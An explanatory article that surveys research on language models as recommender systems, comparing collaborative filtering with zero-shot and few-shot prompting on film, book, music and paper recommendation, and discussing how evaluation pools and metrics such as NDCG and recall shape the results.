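# Language models as recommenders: inferring tastes from text with few or no examples

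## Recommending from ratings and recommending from words

A recommender system predicts which films, books, products or news stories a particular person will like, and ranks them. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divided the systems of its day into two families. Content filtering matches descriptions of items to a description of the user. For the internet radio service Pandora, for example, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the ratings or choices of many other users, without descriptions of the items or the users.

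Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, now offer another way to make recommendations. Someone can write "I like slow, eerie science fiction", or name five favourite films, and a model will suggest more without having been trained on users' ratings. Since 2020 researchers have been testing how good these suggestions are, and how they compare with those from collaborative filtering when it has equally little information about the person.

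### Learning from other people's ratings

Suppose four people have rated some films from 1 to 5, and a system has to guess what Dev would give *Paddington*.

| | *Alien* | *Heat* | *Notting Hill* | *Paddington* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | 5 | 1 | – | ? |

Dev's two ratings are similar to Ana's and Ben's and nothing like Carla's. Ana and Ben both gave *Paddington* a 5, so a guess near 5 is sensible. The system could also have compared the columns for each film, since ratings of *Paddington* rise and fall with those of *Alien*. Neither method uses the fact that one film is about a bear and the other about a monster on a spaceship. These patterns in who liked what are called collaborative signal. They can include regularities that no description of the films would suggest, and Koren and colleagues judged methods that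 use them generally more accurate than content filtering.

Real rating tables are mostly empty. MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings that many of the studies use, has about a million ratings from 6,040 users of some 3,700 films, so more than 95% of its cells are blank. Matrix factorization, a collaborative filtering method, fills in the blanks by giving each user and each item a vector, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists place by place and adding up the products. If each list had only two numbers, Dev's might be (2.0, 0.5) and *Paddington*'s (2.2, 0.8), which gives a predicted rating of 2.0 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.8.

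The system learns the numbers from the known ratings. It starts with arbitrary vectors, predicts a rating it already has, measures the error, and adjusts both vectors slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times across the whole table. Formally, it looks for the user vectors p and item vectors q that minimize the sum, over all known ratings r, of (r − q·p)² + λ(‖q‖² + ‖p‖²). The λ term penalizes large numbers, which stops the method from fitting the few known ratings perfectly and predicting the unknown ones badly. Nobody chooses what each number represents, but sometimes one can be interpreted. In the Netflix ratings, Koren and colleagues found that one number ran from lowbrow comedies and horror at one end to serious films with strong female leads at the other.

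A fuller version of the method starts from averages. In one example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical user named Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so his predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9 before the vectors are used. Such averages account for much of the variation in ratings, so a recommender can seem accurate while ignoring personal taste. Many studies therefore include a popularity baseline, which ranks items by how many people rated them and gives every user the same ranking.

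A new film added to the table has a blank column, so there is no error to measure and its vector stays at its starting values. A new user's row has the same problem, which is called the cold start problem. *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, by Schein, Popescul and Pennock (2002), studied how to recommend items that nobody in a community had yet rated. A user with only a few records is a "near cold start". The records give some information, but Dev's two ratings would fit many different tastes.

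New items are common. Dong, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation*, split five datasets by date, trained on the earlier part and tested on the later. Depending on the dataset, between 32% and 91% of the items to be predicted had no earlier interactions, and news had the highest share. For such items, a recommender can use text instead. Anwaar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation*, use the example of a regular buyer of serums and moisturizers. Similar buyers' purchases are enough to suggest an anti-aging cream. A new facial oil has no buyers yet, but its description mentions chamomile and vitamin E, and a system that handles language can connect those ingredients with a taste for natural skincare.

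### Getting a ranking out of a language model

To get a ranking from a language model, which produces text, experimenters read off the probability it gives to each item's name, ask it to sort a list, or ask it to rate each item. Each method can be zero-shot, where the model gets only the task and the user's information, or few-shot, where the prompt also contains a few solved examples. The prompts below are shortened illustrations.

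| What the experimenter reads | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a title | I like slow, eerie science fiction. Then I would also like *Solaris* | Tastes: family comedies. Films: *Elf*, *Paddington*. Tastes: slow, eerie science fiction. Films: *Solaris* |
| Order of a list | I have watched *Alien*, then *Moon*. Rank these for me: *Elf*, *Heat*, *Solaris*. | After *Alien*, the right recommendation was *Moon*. Now I have watched *Moon* too. Rank these for me: *Elf*, *Heat*, *Solaris*. |
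| A stated rating | I gave *Alien* 5 and *Elf* 2. What would I give *Solaris*, from 1 to 5? Answer with a number only. | Ratings: *Heat* 5, *Elf* 1. Rating for *Ronin*: 4. Ratings: *Alien* 5, *Elf* 2. Rating for *Solaris*: |

To use title probabilities, the experimenter supplies the whole text, title included, and computes how likely the model makes the title given the words before it, so the model writes nothing itself. If the title splits into two pieces, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.5, the title scores 0.01. The experimenter repeats this for each candidate title. In practice researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which leaves the order unchanged. Long titles are at a disadvantage, because every extra piece multiplies the score by a number below one. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near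 Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023), which compared written descriptions of taste with ratings, scored an end-of-text marker along with each title to reduce this disadvantage.

The effect of a film's fame is harder to remove. In *Zero-Shot Recommendation as Language Modeling*, Sileo, Vossen and Raymaekers (2021) found that the model beat chance even when the prompt contained no liked films, because it gives higher probability to titles that people write about often. A title's probability therefore depends on both how well the film suits the person and how often people write about it.

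Sorting a list is the task closest to how people would use a chatbot. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a user's viewing history and a pool of 20 candidate films, asked for a ranking, and matched the titles in the reply against the pool. In about 3% of cases, the model named a film that was not on the list. It also ranked the right film markedly lower when that film appeared near the end of the list. Shuffling the pool, asking three times and merging the answers helped. For the few-shot version, Hou and colleagues built solved examples from the user's own history, reasoning that other people's preferences might only add noise.

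In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) gave language models the titles, genres and ratings of films a user had seen, then asked them to predict, from 1 to 5, how the user would rate a candidate film. Some models gave long explanations or no number, so the prompt had to forbid reasoning. Sorting candidate films by predicted rating ranks them, but whole-number ratings leave many ties.

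The best way to ask a model for recommendations is not obvious. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) distinguishes pointwise ranking, in which the model judges each candidate alone, from listwise ranking, in which it considers several together. Dong and colleagues tried variants of both on the same pools of candidates. Ranking candidates by the probability that the model would answer "Yes" to each put the right video game in the top ten for 4.0% of users, compared with 2.0% both for asking for a score from 0 to 100 and for having the model pick a top ten from the list. For news, the figures were 4.7%, 4.0% and 3.3%. These differences are small and come from subsets of the data, but a model's poor performance in a study may be partly due to how it was asked.

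Recommending with a language model is slow. On one graphics processor, Dong and colleagues' language model with 8 billion parameters scored about 59 user–item pairs a second, while a standard collaborative method scored about 55,000. That is too slow for scoring a whole catalogue, so language models are usually used for reranking, in which a faster method retrieves a pool of candidates and the language model reorders it.

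### Three abilities under one word

A model that recommends *Solaris* to someone who asks for slow, eerie science fiction is matching the request to the film's content. It needs content knowledge (what *Solaris* is like) but no information about the person beyond the request. If the person gives only a list of five films they liked, the model has to infer a preference before it can match anything. The films might all be heists or share a director, or the person might simply watch whatever wins prizes. A model can also predict that someone who likes *Alien* will like *Paddington* because other people who like *Alien* tend to. Only this third method, which uses a pattern across users, is collaborative filtering in the strict sense.

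In practice, the distinction between ratings and text is not sharp, because people write lists. Sileo and colleagues went through Reddit comments from May 2015 and counted 232 runs of three film titles separated by commas, and 196 uses of "Movies like" before a title. Each such list records what one person thinks goes together. A model trained on enough of them may hold some collaborative signal without having been trained on a table of ratings. How much it holds is disputable. Anwaar and colleagues write that recommenders built on language models lack collaborative knowledge because they rely mainly on text. A good score alone does not show which of the abilities produced it.

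The first experiments, on models tiny by current standards, already ran into this. Penha and Hauff (2020), in *What does BERT know about books, movies and music?*, tested BERT, a model that Google had trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. BERT's five most likely words included a correct genre for 30% to 50% of items, depending on the domain. It matched a book review to the right one of two titles 80% of the time, but when asked which of two items users often consumed together with a given one, it was right only about 60% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. Even that may overstate its knowledge of what people consume together. In one of their examples, the choice to go with *Pulp Fiction* is between *Reservoir Dogs* and a teenage romance, and a model could choose correctly knowing only that the first two are Tarantino crime films. Sileo and colleagues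 gave GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, five films a user liked and had it pick out another liked film from a set that also held four disliked ones. It beat matrix factorization only when matrix factorization was trained on fewer than about 50 users, or about 100 for a larger GPT-2. *Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) found that such models did far better than random without training but were strongly biased by the language itself. Even after fine-tuning, they did worse than GRU4Rec, a conventional recommender for sequences of choices. In 2022 Filip Radlinski and colleagues proposed switching to written profiles that users could read and correct.

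### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers test a recommender by hiding some items that the user chose or rated and checking where it ranks them. The most common score is NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places). It runs from 0 to 1, though some studies report it as a percentage.

Sanner and colleagues computed NDCG@10 from the user's ratings. A film that the user rated s has a gain of 2^(s−3) if s is 3 or more and 0 otherwise, so a 5 gives a gain of 4, a 4 gives 2 and a 3 gives 1. They divided each gain by log₂(place + 1), which is 1 for first place, 1.58 for second, 2 for third and 3.46 for tenth. They then added up the results for the ten places and divided the total by the sum that the best possible order would have given.

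Say a recommender lists three films that the user rated 5, 2 and 4, in that order. The sum is 4/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 5.00. The ideal order is 5, 4, 2, which gives 4/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 5.26. The list's score is 5.00/5.26, or 0.95. The worst possible order (2, 4, 5) still scores 3.26/5.26, or 0.62.

Many studies hide only one item per user. The formula then simplifies to 1/log₂(place + 1), and the score is 1 if the hidden item comes first, 0.5 if third, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if below tenth.

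### Why scores from different pools do not compare

An NDCG@10 score means little unless you know which pool of items was ranked. As the three films show, even random order can score high in some pools. Sanner and colleagues had each participant rate 40 films. Random order scored 0.504 on all 40. It scored 0.876 on the films the participant had already seen, because there were only about 11 per person and people had mostly rated them highly. No method scored above 0.902 on those. A score of 0.65 would be near the best on the full set of 40 but far below random order on the films already seen.

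The choice of wrong answers in the pool matters as much. Hou and colleagues ranked MovieLens-1M films under two conditions. In the first, each pool held the film the user watched next and 19 random others. In the second, each pool combined the top three films from each of seven retrieval methods, and might not include the film the user watched next.

| NDCG@10 | Right film and 19 random films | Retrieved films, right one not guaranteed |
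|---|---|---|
| Popularity baseline | 0.523 | 0.041 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.643 | 0.044 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.442 | 0.069 |

Matrix factorization comfortably beats the untrained language model when the other candidates are random films, but loses to it when they are retrieved films. The prompt changed slightly between the two tests, and a sequence model trained on the same ratings beat every other method shown here in both. A trained method can easily rule out most random films. Retrieved films are harder because at least one method has already rated them highly. Matrix factorization was one of the retrieval methods, so the right film had to compete with films that matrix factorization had already ranked highly.

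Dong and colleagues tested the effect of the wrong answers by keeping the right item in every pool and changing only how they chose the others. When they drew the others evenly from the video games in the catalogue, the best collaborative method put the right game in the top ten for 15.7% of users and the language model for 14.3%. When they drew popular games more often, the collaborative figure fell to 8.4% and the language model's rose to 17.1%. The two ways of choosing wrong answers therefore support opposite conclusions about which method is better.

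Guaranteeing that the right item is among the candidates affects scores even more. When Wang (2026) removed this guarantee on three sets of Amazon purchases in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, NDCG@10 fell by 92% to 95%. With one held-out item per user, the average score cannot exceed the share of users whose item is in the candidate pool. For Amazon films, a pool of 100 retrieved candidates contained the right item for 2.95% of users, so even a perfect reranker could have scored no more than 0.0295.

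Testing against random pools of items inflates scores and can also reverse the ranking of two methods, as Krichene and Rendle showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2021). In their example, with a catalogue of 10,000 items, recommender A always puts the right item in 100th place. Recommender C puts it second for one user in five and somewhere between 212th and 5,342nd for the others. Over the full catalogue, C has the better NDCG, counted over all places, at 0.208 against 0.150, and only C ever puts the right item in a user's top ten. Ranked against 99 random items, however, A scores 0.724 and C 0.460. This happens because only about one item in a hundred ranks above the right one in A's list, so a random draw of 99 contains about one such item, and the right item moves from 100th place to about second.

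## Studies in which people describe their own tastes

A fair comparison between a written description and a list of favourites needs both from the same person at about the same time. Rating sites record only the films, so Sanner and colleagues collected both from paid contractors. They recruited 160 and kept 153, after dropping five who did not finish and two who gave every film the same rating.

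### A minute of writing or five film titles

Each rater first wrote a short paragraph about the films they liked and another about the films they disliked, each at least 150 characters long. They then named five films they liked and five they disliked, using a search box that completed titles from the 10,000 most-rated films on MovieLens. Finally, they looked at their choices and wrote both paragraphs again.

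The median rater spent 67 seconds first describing what they liked and 174 seconds naming five films they liked. For dislikes, the times were 38 and 175 seconds. Rewriting the descriptions took 152 seconds for likes and 161 for dislikes, and produced slightly shorter texts that worked no better for recommendation.

Each rater then scored 40 films from 1 to 5, based on a thumbnail and a short plot synopsis, and said which ones they had already seen. The films, ten from each of four sources, appeared in shuffled order.

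| Source of ten films | Already seen | Average rating, seen | Average rating, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks from the 1,000 most-rated films | 22% | 4.21 | 2.93 |
| Random picks from films ranked 1,001 to 5,000 | 16% | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| EASE, using the films the rater had named | 46% | 4.51 | 3.16 |
| BM25, using the rater's description | 24% | 4.38 | 3.11 |

EASE is a collaborative filtering method that learns how strongly liking one film predicts liking another. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight. Here it matched the rater's description against Amazon film reviews. Sanner and colleagues call the 20 random films the unbiased set because the choice of films did not depend on the rater.

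Sanner and colleagues used a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and ranked the 40 films by the probability it gave to each title. They used twelve variants of three types of prompt. In the plainest type, the title directly followed the rater's text. The zero-shot type introduced the text with "I describe the movies I like as follows" and ended with "Then I would also like". The few-shot type put three other raters' descriptions and favourite films before the text. Each type had one version for descriptions, one for lists of films and one for both, and the zero-shot type had three more versions that included dislikes.

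Sanner and colleagues compared these with EASE and three other collaborative filtering methods, including matrix factorization. The collaborative methods were trained on many other people's ratings but were given only a few films for each rater. They tuned EASE on 15 pilot users and left most of the others on a software library's default settings, so better tuning might have raised the collaborative scores.

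People often describe tastes that they do not act on. They subscribe to one sort of podcast, for example, and listen to another. Sanner and colleagues deliberately avoided this well-known problem by collecting everything in questionnaires, because they wanted the two kinds of preference to be as consistent as possible. Their results therefore cannot show whether a description predicts what someone will watch.

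### How much "competitive" means

Sanner and colleagues concluded that recommendations based only on descriptions were competitive with collaborative filtering when little is known about a user. Their main scores are below, with 95% margins. "Films" means that the method received the titles the rater had named.

| NDCG@10 | Unbiased set (20 films) | Unseen films (about 29) | All 40 films |
|---|---|---|---|
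| Random order | 0.532 ± 0.034 | 0.511 ± 0.038 | 0.504 ± 0.032 |
| Popularity baseline | 0.624 ± 0.029 | 0.534 ± 0.036 | 0.595 ± 0.032 |
| BM25, description | 0.623 ± 0.027 | 0.542 ± 0.036 | 0.519 ± 0.032 |
| EASE, films | 0.592 ± 0.030 | 0.559 ± 0.039 | 0.673 ± 0.038 |
| Matrix factorization, films | 0.644 ± 0.029 | 0.573 ± 0.037 | 0.644 ± 0.036 |
| BPR-SLIM, films | 0.617 ± 0.029 | 0.577 ± 0.037 | 0.672 ± 0.037 |
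| PaLM, films, zero-shot | 0.631 ± 0.028 | 0.571 ± 0.037 | 0.659 ± 0.037 |
| PaLM, description, zero-shot | 0.626 ± 0.027 | 0.563 ± 0.034 | 0.612 ± 0.034 |
| PaLM, description, few-shot | 0.650 ± 0.026 | 0.571 ± 0.038 | 0.640 ± 0.036 |
| PaLM, both, zero-shot | 0.634 ± 0.028 | 0.582 ± 0.037 | 0.660 ± 0.038 |
| PaLM, both, few-shot | 0.640 ± 0.028 | 0.570 ± 0.037 | 0.663 ± 0.038 |

On the unbiased set, descriptions with three solved examples scored highest, 0.006 ahead of matrix factorization. On unseen films, they scored 0.006 below BPR-SLIM, another collaborative method. With 153 raters, neither gap is meaningful. If we treat the scores as independent, the difference from matrix factorization has a margin of error of about 0.039, so descriptions could be 0.03 worse or 0.045 better. That range is wide, given that the popularity baseline scored only 0.092 above random order. "Competitive"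 can mean that no difference was found, but the study was too small to rule one out.

Descriptions did not clearly beat the popularity baseline. Without solved examples, they scored 0.626 and the baseline 0.624, so a minute spent describing one's tastes gave essentially no improvement over showing everyone the same famous films. With examples, descriptions scored 0.650, a lead of 0.026 that is within the margin of error. The lead may still be real. Every method ranked the same films for the same raters, so the scores probably rise and fall together, and a rater-by-rater comparison could have detected a smaller difference, but Sanner and colleagues report only a separate margin for each method. On the other hand, 0.650 is the best of twelve prompt variants, and the best of twelve noisy scores is usually a little too high.

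Collaborative filtering hardly did better. On the unbiased set, EASE scored below the popularity baseline, and matrix factorization scored only 0.020 above it. So recommendations based on the descriptions were about as good as those from methods that barely personalized their results because they had so few films to work from. The study doesn't show how the two approaches would compare for a user with fifty ratings.

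Unseen films matter most in practice, as Sanner and colleagues point out, because people rarely want a recommendation for something they have watched. Popularity is a less useful guide to these films, and the personalized methods stand out more. Few-shot descriptions beat random order by 0.060, just above the combined margin of about 0.054, and beat popularity by 0.037, which is below it. But the comparison could favour descriptions, because people rated unseen films by guessing from a synopsis. Someone who has recently written that they like comedies may well give a comedy a 4 after reading its plot, whatever they would think after watching it.

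On all 40 films, EASE leads clearly, with 0.673 against 0.640 for few-shot descriptions. It had an advantage because ten of the 40 were its own top picks, but raters also liked those ten most. Combining the seen and unseen averages above gives EASE's films a mean rating of about 3.8, compared with about 3.4 for BM25's and 3.2 and 3.0 for the two random groups. Much of EASE's high average came from films that people already knew, which made up nearly half of its picks.

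Adding the list of films to the description improved the results little. The combination scored highest on unseen films (0.582 without examples), but on the unbiased set it scored slightly lower than descriptions alone when both had examples. Either PaLM could not combine the two, or a list of five favourites contains much the same information as a one-paragraph description.

Sanner and colleagues report identical scores for zero-shot descriptions with and without dislikes, to three decimals and with the same margins, on all four sets of films. This looks wrong, because an extra paragraph in a prompt almost always shifts the probabilities of the titles at least slightly, and adding disliked films to the list of liked ones lowered the score from 0.659 to 0.647 on all 40 films. Most likely, a row was copied or the dislikes never reached the prompt, so there is effectively no result for adding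 written dislikes to a written description. The other variants still suggest that dislikes help little, and dislikes alone did no better than popularity.

The descriptions may have limited how well any method could do. Sanner and colleagues print three examples, each of which amounts to naming a genre. One includes the sentence "Comedy films are designed to make the audience laugh", which defines comedy without describing the writer's taste. There were also few raters, and they wrote in English and rated only films. Sanner and colleagues call descriptions explainable and open to correction, which would be a reason to prefer them even at equal accuracy, but the experiment did not test either property.

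### Requests that people post for each other

Workers hired to describe their taste may not want to watch anything. In one older collection of staged conversations, a worker asked about film preferences answered that any suggestion would do. People who ask for films on Reddit, the discussion site, usually have something specific in mind, and strangers reply with titles. For *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders*, He, Steck and colleagues (2023) gathered 634,392 film conversations from five Reddit forums, covering 2012 to 2022, and tested language models on about 9,000 from December 2022.

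In this task, unlike Sanner's, the model reads a request and writes 20 titles without a candidate pool. A title counts as correct if the people who replied to the request had suggested it. The usual score is recall, the share of the suggested films that appear in the model's list. Recall@5 is computed on the first five titles and Recall@20 on all 20.

He and colleagues found a flaw in earlier tests of conversational recommenders. The tests counted any film mentioned on the recommender's side of the conversation as a correct recommendation, even if it had already come up, so a program that only copied titles from earlier in the conversation beat most trained systems. When the researchers counted only new films, the number of correct first recommendations fell by more than 60% on average.

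They then retrained four conversational recommenders without the repeated films and compared them with language models given no task-specific training, using the Reddit threads and two collections of staged conversations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat all four recommenders on all three datasets. The scores were still low, with GPT-4's Recall@1 at 0.023 on Reddit and 0.046 on ReDial, the larger of the staged collections. About 95% of the titles from both GPT models matched a film in the IMDb database, so invented films were rare.

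These lists also favored famous films. *The Shawshank Redemption* made up about 1.5% of GPT-4's recommendations for the Reddit requests, while no film made up as much as 0.3% of people's suggestions. GPT-4 also did better on films from English-speaking countries, which dominate the forums.

### Wording against titles

Many requests contain both a description and some example films, as in "something mind-bending, like *Arrival*". To separate the two, He et al. gave the models only the titles, the wording with the titles removed, or the full wording with random films in place of the real ones.

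| Recall@5, new films only | Reddit | ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, wording without titles | 0.075 | 0.102 |
| GPT-4, titles without wording | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Trained collaborative method, titles only | 0.018 | 0.088 |

When the models were given only titles, Recall@5 fell by more than 60% on average across the models and datasets. It fell by less than 10% for the GPT models when titles were removed or replaced with random ones. He et al. conclude that the models recommend mainly from content knowledge. The staged conversations also support this, because models given only titles did about 30% worse than methods trained on those datasets. On Reddit, the language models did better than the trained methods even with titles alone. Nearly 13,000 of the Reddit films were suggested no more than three times, which gives a collaborative method very little to learn from.

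A model given only titles can still match them by content, as with BERT and *Pulp Fiction*, so success with titles alone is weaker evidence of collaborative knowledge (knowledge of who likes what) than He and colleagues take it to be. The 0.028 is at best an upper limit on how much that knowledge helped GPT-4.

The result also seems to conflict with Sanner's, where PaLM did about equally well from five titles (0.631) and from a description (0.626). The difference is probably due to what people wrote. Reddit users describe what they want to watch that night, and their example films only illustrate the request. The contractors described broad tastes such as "comedy", which can be inferred from five favourite comedies, along with a little more. Titles appear to matter less when the description is more specific.

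Film titles in Reddit requests may matter more than the original test suggested. In *Collaborative Retrieval for Large Language Model-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2025) extracted the titles from the same threads again, using a language model that copes with abbreviations and typos. They released the cleaned data as Reddit-v2, repeated the test with random films, and reported that better extraction can considerably change the conclusions. If the original program missed a title, that title stayed in the request when it should have been removed, making titles look less useful than they were.

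### Later models on Reddit requests

In *Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders*, Eberhard, Ruprechter and Helic (2024) tested 38 models on 296 film requests from 2016 and 2017. Crowdworkers had labelled the films, genres and keywords in each request, which makes the data cleaner than data collected automatically. Each model named ten films per request and was scored by F1, which combines recall with the share of the model's titles that were right. The score could not exceed about 0.57 because most threads contained more than ten suggestions.

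GPT-4o, the best model, scored 0.216. The best older method, doc2vec, scored 0.126 by turning texts into vectors and comparing them. Matrix factorization and other collaborative filtering methods had done worse than doc2vec on the same requests. Open models with around 27 billion parameters came close to GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.196 to 0.167 on requests posted after its training data ended, but Eberhard and colleagues do not consider the fall significant.

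Solved examples made no significant difference for most models, although they helped some small ones, such as Mistral 7B, which rose from 0.105 to 0.134. In Sanner's study, three examples had raised the score for descriptions from 0.626 to 0.650, from matching the popularity baseline to apparently beating it. PaLM was only continuing a text, so it may have needed the examples to predict that a film title came next. Newer chat models can follow an instruction to give one.

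Two further studies use the cleaned Reddit-v2 requests. *Rank-GRPO* (2025) introduced a way of training small models to write ranked lists. In its comparison, the older trained systems had a Recall@20 of 0.03 to 0.20, below the 0.215 of untrained GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues' method, which adds collaborative filtering to GPT-4o, reached 0.221. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.096 untrained and 0.237 after training on Reddit threads.

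The most recent test, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), extends the design to books and music and includes GPT-5.6. Its scores are Recall@20 as percentages. The nearest-requests method finds the 200 past requests most similar in wording to the new one and lists what people most often suggested in reply to them. The trained models are the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

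| Recall@20 (%) | Films | Books | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity baseline | 2.8 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Nearest past requests | 15.9 | 21.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, zero-shot | 15.2 | 13.3 | – |
| GPT-5.6, zero-shot | 22.6 | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Trained 2B model | 22.5 | 30.2 | 14.5 |
| Trained 4B model | 25.1 | 31.5 | – |

The popularity baseline, which was hard to beat in Sanner's study, is nearly useless for film requests, because a list of the most famous films does not help someone who asks for slow Brazilian thrillers. The personal information in such requests matters a great deal, and a language model can use it without being trained to make recommendations.

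The nearest-requests method is harder to beat. It uses no information about what any book is about, yet it comes within about two points of GPT-5.6 on books and beats the untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen on both films and books. It relies on a form of collaborative signal, namely what a community recommends to people who ask for similar things. The small trained models get much of their advantage from the same source. On books, the 2B model scored 20.7 after learning to imitate lists written by GPT-5.6, and 30.2 after it was then rewarded for naming what Reddit users had suggested. GPT-5.6 has far more information about books than a 2B model does, but it has not been trained to predict what this forum's users would suggest.

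Exact matching can make a model's recommendations look worse than they are. On music, GPT-5.6 appears to do worse than a fixed list of popular artists. The test required a year with each artist's name, and counted the year as right only if it was close to the artist's birth or the band's formation. In 43% of all its music lines, GPT-5.6 named an artist from the catalogue but gave some other year, often that of a first release. When Li and colleagues explained the convention, its score rose from 7.4 to 12.1. When they ignored years, it scored about 14, level with the trained model.

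GPT-5.6 has also gained surprisingly little on its predecessors. On the same film requests, GPT-4o's Recall@20 was 21.5, 1.1 points lower, and its NDCG@20 was slightly higher (12.0 against 11.6). Film knowledge may no longer limit performance, and the measure may also no longer register improvement. In training threads with several replies, 88% of the suggested films were named by only one person, so even a knowledgeable person's list would match few of the other suggestions. A model gets no credit for suggesting an excellent film that nobody mentioned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recall undercounts good answers for every method.

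### Profiles written by a model

Getting people to write descriptions of their tastes and then rate recommendations is slow and expensive, which may be why researchers have tested the newest models on Reddit requests far more often than on questionnaires like Sanner's. Several studies from 2025 use descriptions written by language models instead.

Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, wanted to compare people's general self-descriptions with their reviews of particular items, but found no human-written data containing both. They instead had a model read five past reviews by each user and write a paragraph summarizing the user's preferences, in the style of Sanner's raters. The same model then predicted the user's rating of a new film, book or recipe. Its predictions were clearly worse with only the summary than with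 the reviews and their scores. Adding the summary to the reviews improved predictions for one of two models on films and worsened them in every other case.

This is weaker evidence against self-descriptions than it looks, because the summary came from the reviews and could only lose information, and a general paragraph gives little idea of how generously someone rates. A person describing their own taste can also draw on hundreds of films they never reviewed. The experiment does suggest that a general statement like "I like action movies" is a poor substitute for what someone wrote about five films.

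Arustashvili and Balog (2025), in *SciNUP*, applied the idea to scientific papers. They took 1,000 researchers with at least ten papers each and split each person's publications by date. GPT-4o or Llama 4 wrote a profile from the titles and abstracts of the earlier half. The right answers were papers the researcher cited in the later half but had neither cited before nor written. Each method ranked 1,000 candidates per researcher, and the wrong ones came mostly from fields in which that person published. The median researcher had 27 right answers.

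| Method | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.287 |
| RM3 (BM25 with added search words) | 0.325 |
| Best neural text-matching model | 0.354 |
| Llama 3 8B, reranking BM25's top 100 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reranking BM25's top 100 | 0.354 |
| RM3, neural model and GPT-4o-mini combined | 0.448 |

RM3 searches once, takes characteristic words from the best results, and searches again. It scores within 0.03 of GPT-4o-mini at a tiny fraction of the cost. Word matching suits a research profile full of terms such as "log-concave distributions" better than a statement like "I like comedies." In *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, Kusano et al. (2025) ranked films and jobs from a user's profile alone. None of four models that compare texts as vectors did significantly better than BM25, also a word-matching method.

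Combining the methods helped much more than choosing between them. Adding up scores based on each paper's rank in the three lists gained 0.094 over the best single method. The methods found different papers, and which one did best varied widely between researchers.

Broad profiles gave worse results with every method. Arustashvili and Balog think this is because several unrelated topics are hard to express in one query. Some broad profiles may also combine the work of different researchers with the same name, because the dataset identifies authors by name. One printed example describes someone who studies an abstract question in operator theory and also works on a Japanese neutrino experiment. Another combines black holes with "pseudo-bosonic operator theory". Each profile could describe one person, but it reads more like two. Only 65 of the 1,000 profiles counted as broad, so a few mix-ups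 could noticeably affect that group's score.

The researchers profiled in SciNUP did not check whether their profiles were accurate. For music, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, used three language models to generate profiles from the streaming histories of 64 participants, and asked each participant to rate how well the descriptions matched their taste, on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Arustashvili and Balog, how well a profile seemed to represent someone correlated only weakly with how well it worked for recommending. A profile can therefore produce good recommendations even if its owner doesn't think it describes them, so a high score on SciNUP does not show that the profiles describe the researchers well.

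## Tests on recorded ratings and purchases

Most tests of recommenders use existing records of what people have rated or bought, instead of asking them questions. Researchers hide part of each person's history, show the recommender the rest, and compare its guesses with the hidden part. This lets a study cover thousands of users, whereas Sanner and colleagues had 153. The hidden part can be a rating, which the model has to predict, or an item, which it has to pick from a list.

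### Predicting a star rating

Kang and colleagues used film ratings from MovieLens-1M and book ratings from Amazon, both on a scale from 1 to 5. They sorted each dataset by date, set aside the last tenth, and drew 2,000 test cases from it. Each prompt listed up to ten of a user's most recent ratings, and the model had to predict that user's rating of one more item. The models ranged from 250 million to 540 billion parameters.

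The main score was the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. One prediction that is off by two stars therefore counts as much as four that are off by one star.

| RMSE (lower is better) | MovieLens | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 1.156 | 0.948 |
| The item's average rating | 0.975 | 0.934 |
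| The user's average rating | 1.020 | 0.853 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.955 | 1.796 |
| Transformer trained on the ratings | 0.885 | 0.814 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 1.046 | 0.889 |
| Flan-U-PaLM (540 billion), zero-shot | 1.068 | 0.957 |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion), fine-tuned | 0.898 | 0.830 |

The trained transformer is the same general type of neural network as a language model, but it learned only from this data. On MovieLens, all three zero-shot models did worse than predicting each film's average rating. Smaller models did even worse without training. Kang and colleagues point out that the same film can have different averages on different sites, so a model that was not given a site's ratings lacks the information to predict what is normal there.

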